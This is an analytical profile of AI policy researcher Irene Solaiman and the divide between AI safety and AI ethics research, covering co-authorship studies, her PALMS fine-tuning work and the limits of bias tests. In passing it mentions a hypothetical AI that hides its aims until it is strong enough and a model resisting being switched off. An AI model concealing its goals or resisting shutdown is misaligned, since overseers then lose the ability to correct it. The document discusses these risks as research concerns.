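# Irene Solaiman on bridging AI safety and AI ethics

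## The two research communities and Solaiman's work in both

Irene Solaiman (born 1995) is an American researcher in AI policy. Since 2022 she has worked at Hugging Face, which runs a widely used public platform for sharing AI models. Before that she studied bias and led public policy at OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT. Her work spans two fields whose members often treat each other as rivals. One group worries chiefly about very large harms that AI might do in the future, and the other about harms that AI already does. Solaiman treats both concerns as parts of one problem. Readers must piece together her position from interviews, papers with many co-authors and decisions she helped to make, because she has published no single treatise on the subject.

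### Two fields and a quarrel

In its wide sense, "AI safety" means research on preventing serious harm of any kind from AI. As the name of a community, it means research centred on severe, catastrophic or existential risk, where misuse of AI or loss of control over it could do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. A typical question for this community is how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer check. Some of its members count only technical work on the behaviour of future systems as AI safety, which leaves out policy and misuse and therefore nearly all of Solaiman's work.

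AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI, centred on harms that already occur. A typical question here is whether commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru put that question to three companies' products in 2018, and the answer was yes, by a wide margin.)

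AI safety and AI ethics have different intellectual origins. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety community to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would follow if machines became far more intelligent than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recast such worries as a list of engineering problems, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, made preventing extinction a moral priority. AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to find a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to find that the system has learned an old injustice and is applying it at scale.

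The two communities quarrel largely over attention and money, though their differences don't require them to be in conflict. Critics on the ethics side say that talk of unlikely future disasters draws funding, talent and public concern away from people AI is harming now, many of them in already disadvantaged groups. Critics on the safety side say that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right and still give an engineer nothing definite to change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller describe both complaints without judging between them.

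These positions predate 2023, but that year the argument moved into the newspapers. In December 2022 Gebru had published an essay in *Wired* that called effective altruism's brand of AI safety dangerous. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Roytburg and Miller cite the broad support for that pause as a sign of common ground. This seems generous, since Gebru and her co-authors on a well-known 2021 critique of large language models publicly attacked the letter for dwelling on imagined futures. In May the heads of several leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Sasha Luccioni, then a colleague of Solaiman's at Hugging Face, gave a TED talk titled "AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think".

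### How separate the communities are

Conference papers are a better guide to how researchers behave than public disputes are. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They searched for candidate papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those that did not belong, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

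Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. They counted a paper with only safety keywords as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers, and only 609 mixed papers, or 9.5% of the total. They scored each person the same way, using all of that person's papers. They then drew a network linking people who had written together, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

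The main result is that 83.1% of the collaborations in this network stay inside one field. The share is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts only once in the total but appears in both fields' shares. The three figures agree to the decimal if the network contains only these two groups. In that case, people who chose collaborators without regard to field would still stay inside their own about 51% of the time, so the gap to explain is between 51% and 83%.

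That gap is large, but two features of the method are reasons to interpret it cautiously. First, 2,328 authors in the network, or 51%, have mixed scores. If the count has only two groups, these people were either left out or assigned to one side, even though their work spans both communities. Second, an author's score comes from their papers, so co-authors share part of what determines their labels. This alone creates some similarity between co-authors, and the study's statistical checks, which shuffle the labels or rewire the network, do not remove it.

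The study's other main finding is that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The abstract refers to papers, but the figure comes from a table of authors. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then counted how many of these chains pass through the best-connected people. They repeated this on networks with the safety and ethics labels assigned at random, and on networks with the co-author links rearranged at random while each author kept the same number of links.

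| Share of cross-field chains passing through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Lines redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The middle column matters most. When the labels "safety" and "ethics" are assigned at random, the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the chains, less than two points below the real figure. So the result mainly reflects how prolific authors connect this network, however it is divided, and only slightly reflects the division between safety and ethics. A less quoted figure is better evidence of a real gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% in a network with random labels. When Roytburg and Miller deleted the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaboration inside one field also rose from 83.1%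 to 90.7%. This suggests that much of the contact between the fields depends on a fairly small number of people.

Co-authorship cannot show whether the two sides agree. Researchers who share a view of what matters may never write together because they attend different conferences and draw on different funders, while people who write a narrow technical paper together may disagree about everything else. Roytburg and Miller accept this, and describe their findings as a measure of social and institutional separation. They did not look at who reads or cites whom, and they left out journals, industry reports and preprints (papers posted before peer review). Leaving out preprints matters for Solaiman, because a count of conference papers could easily miss someone who does most of her bridging elsewhere. An online index of computer science authors, in its entry *Irene Solaiman*, lists four of her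 papers from 2025 and 2026 as preprints, on worn-out benchmarks, power in the market for open models, who evaluates the social effects of AI, and access to AI systems.

### From human rights to AI policy

Solaiman came to AI from outside computing. She took a bachelor's degree in international relations at the University of Maryland and then worked on human rights policy and crisis intervention. In Women in AI Ethics' *#IamthefutureofAI*, an interview for a campaign about careers in the field, she calls that work meaningful but more than her mental health could sustain. On a podcast by the Finnish technology company Siili, she attributed the strain to "reading a lot of human rights violations". She went to the Harvard Kennedy School for a master's degree in public policy, looking for another way to have as much effect on people's well-being. There she learned to code and encountered generative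 modelling, the branch of AI that produces text and images. She says she was drawn to a field full of questions that nobody had yet asked. At Harvard she also held a student fellowship on the ethics and governance of AI at the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society.

At OpenAI, Solaiman had two jobs that most organisations keep separate. According to The Gradient's *Irene Solaiman*, the page for a podcast episode with her, she started and led the company's research on bias and social impact, meaning the effects of an AI system on people, groups and institutions, and also led its public policy. A profile from her time there, OECD's *Irene Solaiman*, describes her policy job as working with lawmakers and researchers to shape "safe, beneficial AI", and gives her research background as social impact and fairness. The profile combines the safety community's language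 with a background in the ethics community's research, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have found that combination unusual in 2019.

Solaiman did both jobs during the release of GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI published in steps on her recommendation. As a researcher, she tested the GPT models in Bengali, a language of her family's country of origin, Bangladesh, when most such research was in English. She later co-wrote a paper on adjusting GPT-3's behaviour toward chosen values, which earned a spotlight at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences. Some accounts credit her as the first person to test large language models for social bias, but that is hard to establish because academic researchers published bias tests of GPT-2 in the same year as OpenAI.

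Solaiman told Women in AI Ethics that when she entered bias research it was "not nearly as well-resourced as it is today", and that she is glad she "charged forward" anyway and that other researchers fought to make the area prominent. This is a recollection without budgets or head counts, and it doesn't establish whether OpenAI in particular gave the work too few resources. The growth in resources she describes is plausible, since the combined yearly number of safety and ethics papers in the conference data rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. However, those totals don't separate bias from other topics, and they start a year after her first work on GPT-2.

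After OpenAI, she spent almost a year at Zillow, an American property website, where she built the company's AI policy. She joined Hugging Face as policy director in April 2022 and, she told Siili, built its policy framework from nothing. She became chief policy officer in 2025.

Solaiman's employer, Hugging Face, may soon have a new owner. On September 3, 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy it for about $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), says the platform has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, and promises that it will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia hardware. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal,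 Reuters reports*. The sale had not closed by December 4, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the target. With or without the sale, Hugging Face's business matters when reading Solaiman's work. The company depends on people sharing models, so as its head of policy she has a professional stake in the view that sharing can be made safe enough.

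### At home in both

Solaiman appears before both communities, and the labels she is given do not always match the audience. The interview with Women in AI Ethics ends with a biography that calls her "an AI safety and policy expert". SCAI's *Irene SOLAIMAN* (2023), a profile for a conference run by the government of Singapore, uses the same phrase, and both list value alignment, responsible releases and the fight against misuse as her research. The repeated wording suggests that she or her office supplied the text. If so, the two biographies count as a single piece of evidence, though a good one, for how she wishes to be known. MIT Technology Review also applies the term broadly in Innovators Under 35's *Irene Solaiman* (2023). It places her efforts to have a community's cultural values considered before a system is introduced there under "other aspects of AI safety", though many people in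 the safety community would call that work ethics.

She also spoke at a 2025 policy conference held by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Its report on the event, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), lists a short talk by her on accessibility. Other speakers covered export controls on chips, power supply for data centres and technical ways to verify agreements about AI. Her subject, who can use AI systems, was unusual at a conference where much of the programme was about how governments might control them.

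In her interview with Women in AI Ethics, Solaiman describes a divide between disciplines, which is different from the divide between research communities that Roytburg and Miller measured. She recalls often being "the only person in the room with a social science perspective" and says this should change. She responded by learning how a particular system worked, such as a language model, until she could make her points in a form engineers could use. She adds that computer scientists would build systems that work better for different people if they knew some social science. She does not mention a conflict between those who fear extinction and those who fear discrimination.

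Solaiman comes closest to joining ethics and safety in her conversation with Siili. She says she learned at OpenAI that nobody can build "robust ethical frameworks or safety measures" without knowing what the systems can and cannot do. Both fields would then need the same technical knowledge, but they may not share a subject. Someone could agree with her and still believe that one of the two deserves nearly all the money.

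## The argument for treating present and catastrophic harms together

The argument below is a reconstruction. It borrows support from authors who reach conclusions similar to Solaiman's, and she might reject parts of it.

1. A harm is a safety matter because of what an AI system does to people, whether it happens now or later.
2. The same systems cause both kinds of harm, and developers and regulators deal with both at the same decisions.
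3. The definition of "safety" settles who counts as a safety researcher, and so who gets money and access.
4. Therefore, people who test, release and regulate AI systems should consider both kinds of harm together, with experts on each taking part.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises. Someone could accept all three and still think that two specialised groups, each with its own budget, would prevent more harm than one group with a wide brief. The argument depends on the further assumption that the drawbacks of separating the work outweigh the benefits, and the hardest objections are to this assumption.

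### Harm now and harm later

Solaiman came closest to stating the first premise on November 8, 2023, before the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. In the committee's transcript, *Large language models* (2023), Lord Hall of Birkenhead asks her whether safety tests before release should be compulsory and what they should examine. She responds by asking what belongs "under the safety umbrella", then names bias and environmental impact. Lord Hall had used the word "safety" first, so she may only have been following him, but she could have said that bias was a separate subject and didn't. In her interview with Siili, she says that developers should ask "To whom is this content harmful?" and how the harm varies between cultures. Those questions are about who suffers a harm, so they apply regardless of when it occurs.

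The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give this premise its fullest defence in *What Is AI Safety?*. They hold that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. The main rival definition covers only catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models, and that a method for making a model resist hostile inputs has no special connection to catastrophe. The narrow definition would therefore exclude much of what everyone already calls safety research. This argument works well against the narrowest definition, but less well against a moderate one that limits safety to severe harm but includes any method that helps to prevent it.

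An obvious objection is that catastrophic harm differs in scale and cannot be undone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers the possibility that machines will replace people as the leading intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but he adds that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention (quoted in Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

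John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems who gave evidence beside Solaiman, offered the basis for a reply. Where regulators can detect a fault easily and correct it quickly, for instance by paying compensation, he would let them be flexible and judge a product after it is in use. He would require much more approval in advance where the harm is irreversible, such as the death of an airline passenger. This is a single safety regime with stricter rules for irreversible harm. Aviation safety already treats a broken arm in turbulence and a crash as parts of one subject. The scale and irreversibility of a harm are reasons for stricter rules, and perhaps for more money, but not for a separate field.

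The reply has a limit, though. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied accidents and changed the rules afterwards, which would be impossible after human extinction. So even if the first premise is right about what counts as a safety matter, the methods that work for ordinary harms can fail for the worst ones.

### Shared causes and separate remedies

Some causes are common to both kinds of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that when language models produce hate speech or instructions for making bombs, both come from the models' training text. Commercial pressure is another shared cause. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the safety researcher David Krueger describes a company that could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The company keeps the money while the world carries the risk, so it has too little reason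 to hold back. A company that profits from a biased hiring tool is in much the same position.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented a more formal link at a Stanford workshop in November 2023, where researchers from both communities met and Solaiman also spoke. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) summarise his argument in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. It starts from a mathematical result he obtained with Simon Zhuang. Suppose a person cares about several independent things and gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. Under mild assumptions, a machine that pursues the goal for long enough will leave the person arbitrarily badly off, because it keeps taking from what the goal omits to get more of what it includes. This is a standard worry about powerful AI. Hadfield-Menell then applied the same mathematics to a case where each thing matters to a different person. If the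 designers of a recommendation system ignore somebody, that person ends up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits, which is a standard complaint in AI ethics. Some in the audience doubted how far the result applies to real systems. If the things people care about are linked, serving one person may also help another whom the designers forgot.

Present and catastrophic harms may share a cause and still need different remedies. A company could train its model to treat job applicants equally and learn nothing about whether a more capable successor would resist being switched off. Häggström describes the fear that an AI system might conceal its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. Such a system would easily pass a bias test. The research literature also suggests that the remedies differ. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared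 the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers often bring affected people into the design of a system, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, a method that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers.

This does not undermine the second premise, which is about decisions. A company that releases a model releases its biases and its dangerous abilities together, whichever specialists tested for each. But Solaiman distinguishes narrow systems, such as a program that estimates house prices, from generative ones with no fixed use. The house-price program may undervalue homes in some neighbourhoods, but it will never help anyone build a weapon. The second premise is false for narrow systems of this kind, and much of AI ethics concerns them.

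### Who counts as a safety researcher

The evidence that Solaiman holds the third premise is thinner. The outline of her 2023 podcast with The Gradient lists the questions "What constitutes safety and who gets resourced?" at about 21 minutes, but the wording is the programme's and doesn't show her answer. She was more direct about access in the House of Lords, where she said researchers feared they could not do "the more social side of research" because companies gave them too little access to their models. She said that being able to send a model questions and read its replies may not be enough for someone trying to reduce its bias. She also told the committee to treat industry witnesses with some scepticism, which is fair advice for her own evidence on access, since wider access to models suits her employer.

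At the Stanford workshop, someone asked Solaiman how evaluations could have any influence. According to Valenzuela and Harding, she answered that it depends on the topic, and that finding a model might promote terrorism is likely to have more effect. If she is right, a researcher with equally good evidence of bias will get less of a response. This only partly supports the third premise, because it suggests that the subject of a finding matters at least as much as whether anyone calls it a safety issue.

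If the definition determines where money goes, however, widening it takes money from somebody. This is the main objection to a merged field, and people on both sides raise it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a long-standing worry in the safety community that everyday concerns would push extreme risks out of legislation altogether. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, a participant at an industry meeting worries that if content moderation, a political matter, is grouped with the apolitical goal of preventing bioweapons, conservatives might dismiss the whole subject as "woke AI".

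People in AI ethics fear that AI safety will absorb their field. In a speech on November 1, 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, acknowledges that many people applauded the mention of current harms, but objects that the speech anchored policymaking to "safe AI". The objection has some merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves accept that questions about power, legitimacy and justice for people already harmed fall largely outside a field devoted to preventing harm. Someone refused a loan by an accurate system may deserve an explanation, even if giving one prevents no harm. If AI ethics became part of AI safety, such questions might no longer have a field devoted to them.

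Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the fear of dilution by arguing that a wider field would only stop giving catastrophic risk *automatic* priority. Work on catastrophe will still come first if it prevents the most harm, though they suspect that it won't. However, they define their wider field as one that ranks projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. Such a field could hardly do worse than its rivals, but no existing field works that way. Funders also respond to fashion, politics and ease of measurement, and research on a disaster that may never happen is hard to measure.

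A little evidence bears on whether the two causes compete for attention. Häggström cites a study by Erich Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose in the months after extinction risk filled the news in spring 2023. GPT-4 also came out that spring, so the publicity about extinction may not have caused the rise. Häggström also cites an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems. Both results count against the claim that talk of extinction takes attention and resources away from AI ethics. Neither study tests the opposite fear, that a merged field would take them away from research on extinction.

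Treating present and catastrophic harms together does not require a merged budget, however. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) proposes that one institution should give different concerns to different teams. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and say that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. The first proposal is easier to defend, because separate teams can protect research on extreme risks while bringing their findings to the same decision. Krueger admits that ethics researchers have relevant expertise in governance and that almost nobody in his own community understands them well. The first proposal would also reduce this drawback of separation.

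### Labor effects as a test

Labor effects are a good test of the argument because they range from one person's lost job to a change in who holds power in a society. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers study AI's current and near-term effects on working conditions in much more detail, while safety researchers are more interested in what the world would look like after machines reach general human-level ability. Transformer connects public anxiety about jobs with "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of their future as the economy and the state come to depend on them less. On that view, a translator who loses clients this year is an early case of something that could become catastrophic, though present job losses do not establish that forecast.

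Solaiman told the House of Lords committee that "some risks cannot be assessed until deployment". She gave the example of labor, saying that nobody will fully understand how language models affect work until the models have been part of the economy for a set period. She therefore wanted repeated assessments after release as well as tests before it.

The first premise applies well to this case, because losing a livelihood harms a person even when an employer makes the decision and the AI system only makes it attractive. The second premise is harder to apply. The effect on work builds up from many companies' models and thousands of employers' choices, so no single release decision produces all of it. A developer can promise to collect evidence, but it cannot weigh the harm yet because nobody can measure it.

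Before release, developers may be as unable to assess the risk of losing control of a system as they are to assess its effects on employment, but the two risks call for different responses. If a government finds after two years that clerks are losing work, it can support them, retrain them or change the law, though these remedies are slow and incomplete. It is therefore reasonable to wait until after release to learn about effects on employment, but not about the risk of extinction, which would have no remedy. Solaiman's combination of tests before release and assessments afterwards leaves room for both cases, but it does not tell a developer when being unable to assess a risk is a reason to delay release.

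The third premise is the strongest. Under a narrow definition of safety, a labor economist has no claim to a seat on a safety body. If the forecast of gradual disempowerment is even partly right, that body would lack the person most likely to notice when it begins. Solaiman told the committee that no organisation, however large, has all the expertise needed to analyse a system, and that governments should build capacity for each area of risk.

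### Comparing the harms

Even if the argument succeeds and the same people consider both kinds of harm, they still have to decide what to do first. That decision can depend on how likely the uncertain harm is. In an invented example, one harm is certain to reach 1 million people, and there is a 1% chance of the same harm reaching 1 billion. The expected number of victims in the second case is 10 million, so the uncertain harm looks ten times as bad. If the chance is only 0.05%, the expected number falls to 500,000, and the certain harm looks twice as bad.

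The two harms are equal at a probability of 0.1%. Anyone using this method has to know whether the true probability is above or below 0.1%, and no record of past cases can settle that for an event that has never happened. Bristow and colleagues think one root difference between the communities is how likely they consider uncontrollable AI to be, and that disputes over urgency and money follow from it. Critics on the ethics side also object to putting numbers on such scenarios without evidence.

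Agreement on the probability would not end the matter. Bristow and colleagues associate safety research with utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally and aim to protect the greatest number. They associate ethics research with giving extra weight to people who are already badly off. If the 1 million certain victims are poor and someone counts harm to them double, the break-even chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent gets a far lower figure. (Häggström still finds that last argument valid but no longer likes to use it in public debate, since the danger to people now alive seems to him reason enough.)

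The size of a harm is also a poor guide to spending, which should depend on how much a programme changes the outcome. A programme that spares a tenth of the certain victims helps 100,000 people. A programme that cuts the chance of the larger harm by 0.01 percentage points, whether from 1% to 0.99% or from 0.05% to 0.04%, helps the same number on average. A person could therefore accept every premise of the reconstructed argument and still give nearly all the money to one side.

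### Other answers to the split

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks the two fields differ mainly in emphasis. In his reading of the literature, calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists. He wants an alliance against "accelerationists", who believe that excessive caution is the greatest threat to the benefits of AI. But he also treats whether extinction risk is real as a core question, argues at length that it is, and then speculates about the psychology of ethicists who disagree, which makes the alliance hard for them to accept. The argument reconstructed from Solaiman's work requires less agreement, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still agree to examine severe misuse and bias as part of the same decision.

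Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a "false binary". They argue that people disagree about many things, including how fast AI will advance, whether open models are dangerous and how much power companies should have, and that people's positions often don't line up with either camp. They also argue, in a point very close to the first premise, that reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that discrimination by the police is not a safety matter for the people who suffer it. "False" may be too strong, since their own account includes real differences over probabilities and values. They ask people to test disputed claims where they can, and to say openly when they agree with the other side.

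Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer the most useful vocabulary for placing Solaiman. They describe four ways of handling the divide:

- *Radical confrontation* is the attempt to discredit the other side.
- *Disengagement* is the refusal to discuss the disagreement.
- *Compartmentalized coexistence* means sharing conferences and committees while each side keeps to its own agenda.
- *Critical bridging*, which they favour, means stating the disagreements openly and working together where that is possible.

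Bridging can connect communities, worldviews or problems. The study concentrates on problems and finds several that both fields work on, including unreliable benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), systems that nobody can explain, and weak governance. It acknowledges that a shared topic can hide different aims. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone responsible after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. The evidence is also fairly coarse, because one person sorted all 3,550 papers by title and abstract.

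Solaiman bridges the two fields mostly by working on evaluation and release, practical problems that people concerned with either kind of harm have to handle. To a smaller extent, she bridges their communities by speaking at events such as the Stanford workshop. She has done little to bridge their worldviews, which would require an account of how to weigh a certain harm to a few against a possible harm to everyone. Even her work on shared problems can come close to compartmentalized coexistence. She told the House of Lords committee that she was working "explicitly on the social harms side", which leaves the catastrophic side to somebody else. Work on the two will come together only if someone designs a test or makes a release decision that covers both.

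## Evaluation methods for social harms and severe risks

### Teaching a model chosen values

Some of Solaiman's early technical work began with a practical problem at OpenAI. GPT-3, the company's large language model of 2020, sometimes produced racist or otherwise harmful text, and training a new model from scratch for every standard of good behaviour would have cost far too much. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried fine-tuning instead, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Their process has seven steps:

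1. Choose the sensitive topics.
2. Write down how the model should behave on each one.
3. Write questions that give the model a chance to show this behaviour.
4. Write answers that fit the positions from step 2.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers.
6. Test it on new questions.
7. Use its failures to revise the positions, questions or answers, and repeat.

On one of their eight topics, human characteristics and behaviour, they held that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. The question was "What makes a person beautiful?", and a professional writer wrote an answer explaining that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. The dataset had 80 questions, with answers of 40 to 340 words. Only ten questions targeted topics on which the model had done badly. The other 70 covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy.

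Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). They compared these with the original models and with control models fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, in case good writing alone made the difference. They used three kinds of measurement:

- *Toxicity scores* came from Perspective, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic.
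- *Human ratings* came from three people per text, who did not know which model had written it and scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the chosen position.
- *Word counts* showed which words each model used most often to describe people of a given gender, religion or race, over 800 outputs per prompt.

The fine-tuned models had lower average toxicity and higher human ratings than the originals, with the largest gains in the largest models. The control models' toxicity was in between. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, so the models had learned more than a list of answers. They also kept most of their abilities. On 18 tests of arithmetic, language and knowledge, the largest fine-tuned model stayed within 3% of the original, although it did slightly worse on 12.

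The word counts were more mixed. The original models' top words for women included a slur and a body part. The fine-tuned models produced "Independent", but also "Tomboy". For Muslims, the largest fine-tuned model dropped a reference to Islamism and produced "Heterosexual", while some smaller fine-tuned models still produced "Terrorism". Fine-tuning removed some associations and introduced others, which an average toxicity score would hardly reveal.

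The human ratings have a more basic limit, because they measure agreement with positions that Solaiman and Dennison wrote themselves. They thought the method could teach a model nearly any position, which presumably includes a government's propaganda, so someone has to choose good values before using PALMS. Solaiman and Dennison drew theirs from US and international human rights law, and wrote that the power to define appropriate behaviour everywhere "cannot rest in any one entity". For example, their position on health opposes presenting unconventional medicine, including traditional herbal medicine, as a scientific alternative to medical treatment. This rule is sensible for an American company but contested in countries such as India and China, where traditional medicine is part of the official health system.

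*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on value conflicts in GPT-3, adds that the values of the engineers, the writers and the people who rate the outputs all matter. It also says the process takes a lot of labour, time and money, whereas Solaiman and Dennison call it relatively cheap. Both descriptions are fair. Eighty answers are cheap for one company applying one culture's standards, but Solaiman and Dennison admit that writing a dataset for every affected culture would be very hard, and that fixing one position for a large group can silence minorities within it.

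Later researchers tried to share the choice more widely. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's account of the 2023 Stanford workshop, describes two attempts. Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic presented rules that members of the public had drawn up online, which did modestly better on bias tests than rules written by researchers. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind drew rules from focus groups of people in marginalised American communities. Someone still has to pick the participants and settle their disagreements. Fine-tuning may also come too late to remove biases that a model acquired in its main training, as the leftover associations in PALMS suggest.

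PALMS only partly succeeds as an attempt to bridge the two fields. It covers discrimination and beauty standards as well as terrorism and threats of violence, and Solaiman and Dennison describe the work as progress on alignment, the safety community's word for making AI act as people intend. But they tested only what the models wrote in reply to questions, not whether a model could help someone carry out an attack or whether it might conceal what it was doing.

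### A guide to social impacts

PALMS left out most of the ways an AI system can affect people. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) lists many more and is a guide to existing tests and their gaps. To develop it, the team held two workshops for thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, then invited thirty more researchers to a conference session. They later revised the guide for an Oxford handbook.

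The guide separates a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has given them a particular use, from its effects among people and in society. The reason is practical. An engineer can measure the electricity that a model uses in training without knowing who its users will be. Nobody can measure a loss of trust in the news that way, because it depends on what people publish with the model and who believes it. The categories are:

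- *In the technical system:* bias and stereotyping; the handling of offensive or culturally sensitive material; disparate performance, which means working less well for some groups than for others; energy use and carbon emissions; privacy; the price of building and running the system; and the labor of preparing data and moderating content.
- *Among people and in society:* trustworthiness and personal autonomy; inequality and violence, including the exclusion of marginalised groups; the concentration of authority; jobs and creative work; and effects on the natural environment and on who can take part in AI research.

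Bias is in the technical list, but inequality, which bias can worsen, is in the social list. Misinformation comes under trustworthiness, and the suggested tests include repeated surveys of how much people trust AI systems and the media. Labor is in both. The technical list covers the people who label training data and screen out disturbing material, and evaluators can check their pay and psychological support. The social list covers everyone else's jobs, and evaluators would look at unemployment, wages and the kinds of work that appear or disappear.

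The guide covers severe risks only briefly. Under concentration of authority, a subsection on weapons and surveillance mentions a few tests of whether language models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The guide has no category for losing control of an AI system, because Solaiman and colleagues cover harms that people have already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods. They therefore include catastrophic risks from misuse, but hardly any of the catastrophic risks that most worry many safety researchers.

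They also recommend giving all the categories equal importance. This is understandable as a protest against neglect, because developers would otherwise test what is easy or could embarrass them and skip the rest. But it is poor advice for spending a limited budget. It would treat the price of running a model as equal in importance to privacy and bias, whatever the system was for, and it doesn't help an evaluator compare any of these with the risk from weapons.

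### What a bias test misses

Measurements can miss much of a harm, as bias shows. If an employer uses a language model to summarise job applications, and the model tends to describe women as helpful and men as decisive, women with equally good records may get fewer interviews.

To test a system for gender bias before release, an evaluator might use WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. For example, a sentence might say that a mechanic thanks a receptionist "because she had found the keys". The system has to identify the receptionist as "she". The evaluator then changes "she" to "he", which should not affect the system's accuracy. If the system makes more mistakes when the pronoun goes against the stereotype, the difference in accuracy measures its gender bias.

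Solaiman told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, according to its transcript, that WinoBias treats gender as "very binary" and gives some insight into a model, but cannot show how biased it will be in a real setting. A pronoun test leaves out people who are neither men nor women. It also cannot detect a bias against, say, older Black women that does not extend to women in general. A model could pass the test and still write the employer's unfair summaries, since working out whom a pronoun refers to and describing a person are different tasks.

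She was equally critical of toxicity scores. After another witness listed toxicity among the things to test, she replied that it is "a very fuzzy term" with many warning signs in how people measure it. Solaiman and colleagues write in their guide that automatic scoring tools wrongly flag ordinary identity terms as toxic and miss insults in coded language. A developer who trained a model to lower its score could therefore teach it to avoid mentioning some groups.

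These criticisms also apply to her own earlier work. PALMS used Perspective to score toxicity and counted words only for "he" and "she". Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged both weaknesses in the paper and added human ratings because of them. Her 2023 evidence is more credible because she had tried these measures herself and found them inadequate.

She told the committee that "the best assessment happens contextually", with tests designed for a particular risk. John McDermid gave the example of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis in adults. It may give bad advice on a children's ward, so its score on adult cases would mislead the doctors there. To test in context, the employer would give the model applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent gender and see whom the recruiters invite.

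Nobody can run such a test until someone has chosen a use, and a general model may have thousands of uses its developer never hears about. Tests of the base system are still worth running, because they can find behaviour that would be unacceptable in any use. But a good result on them is weak evidence that any particular use is fair.

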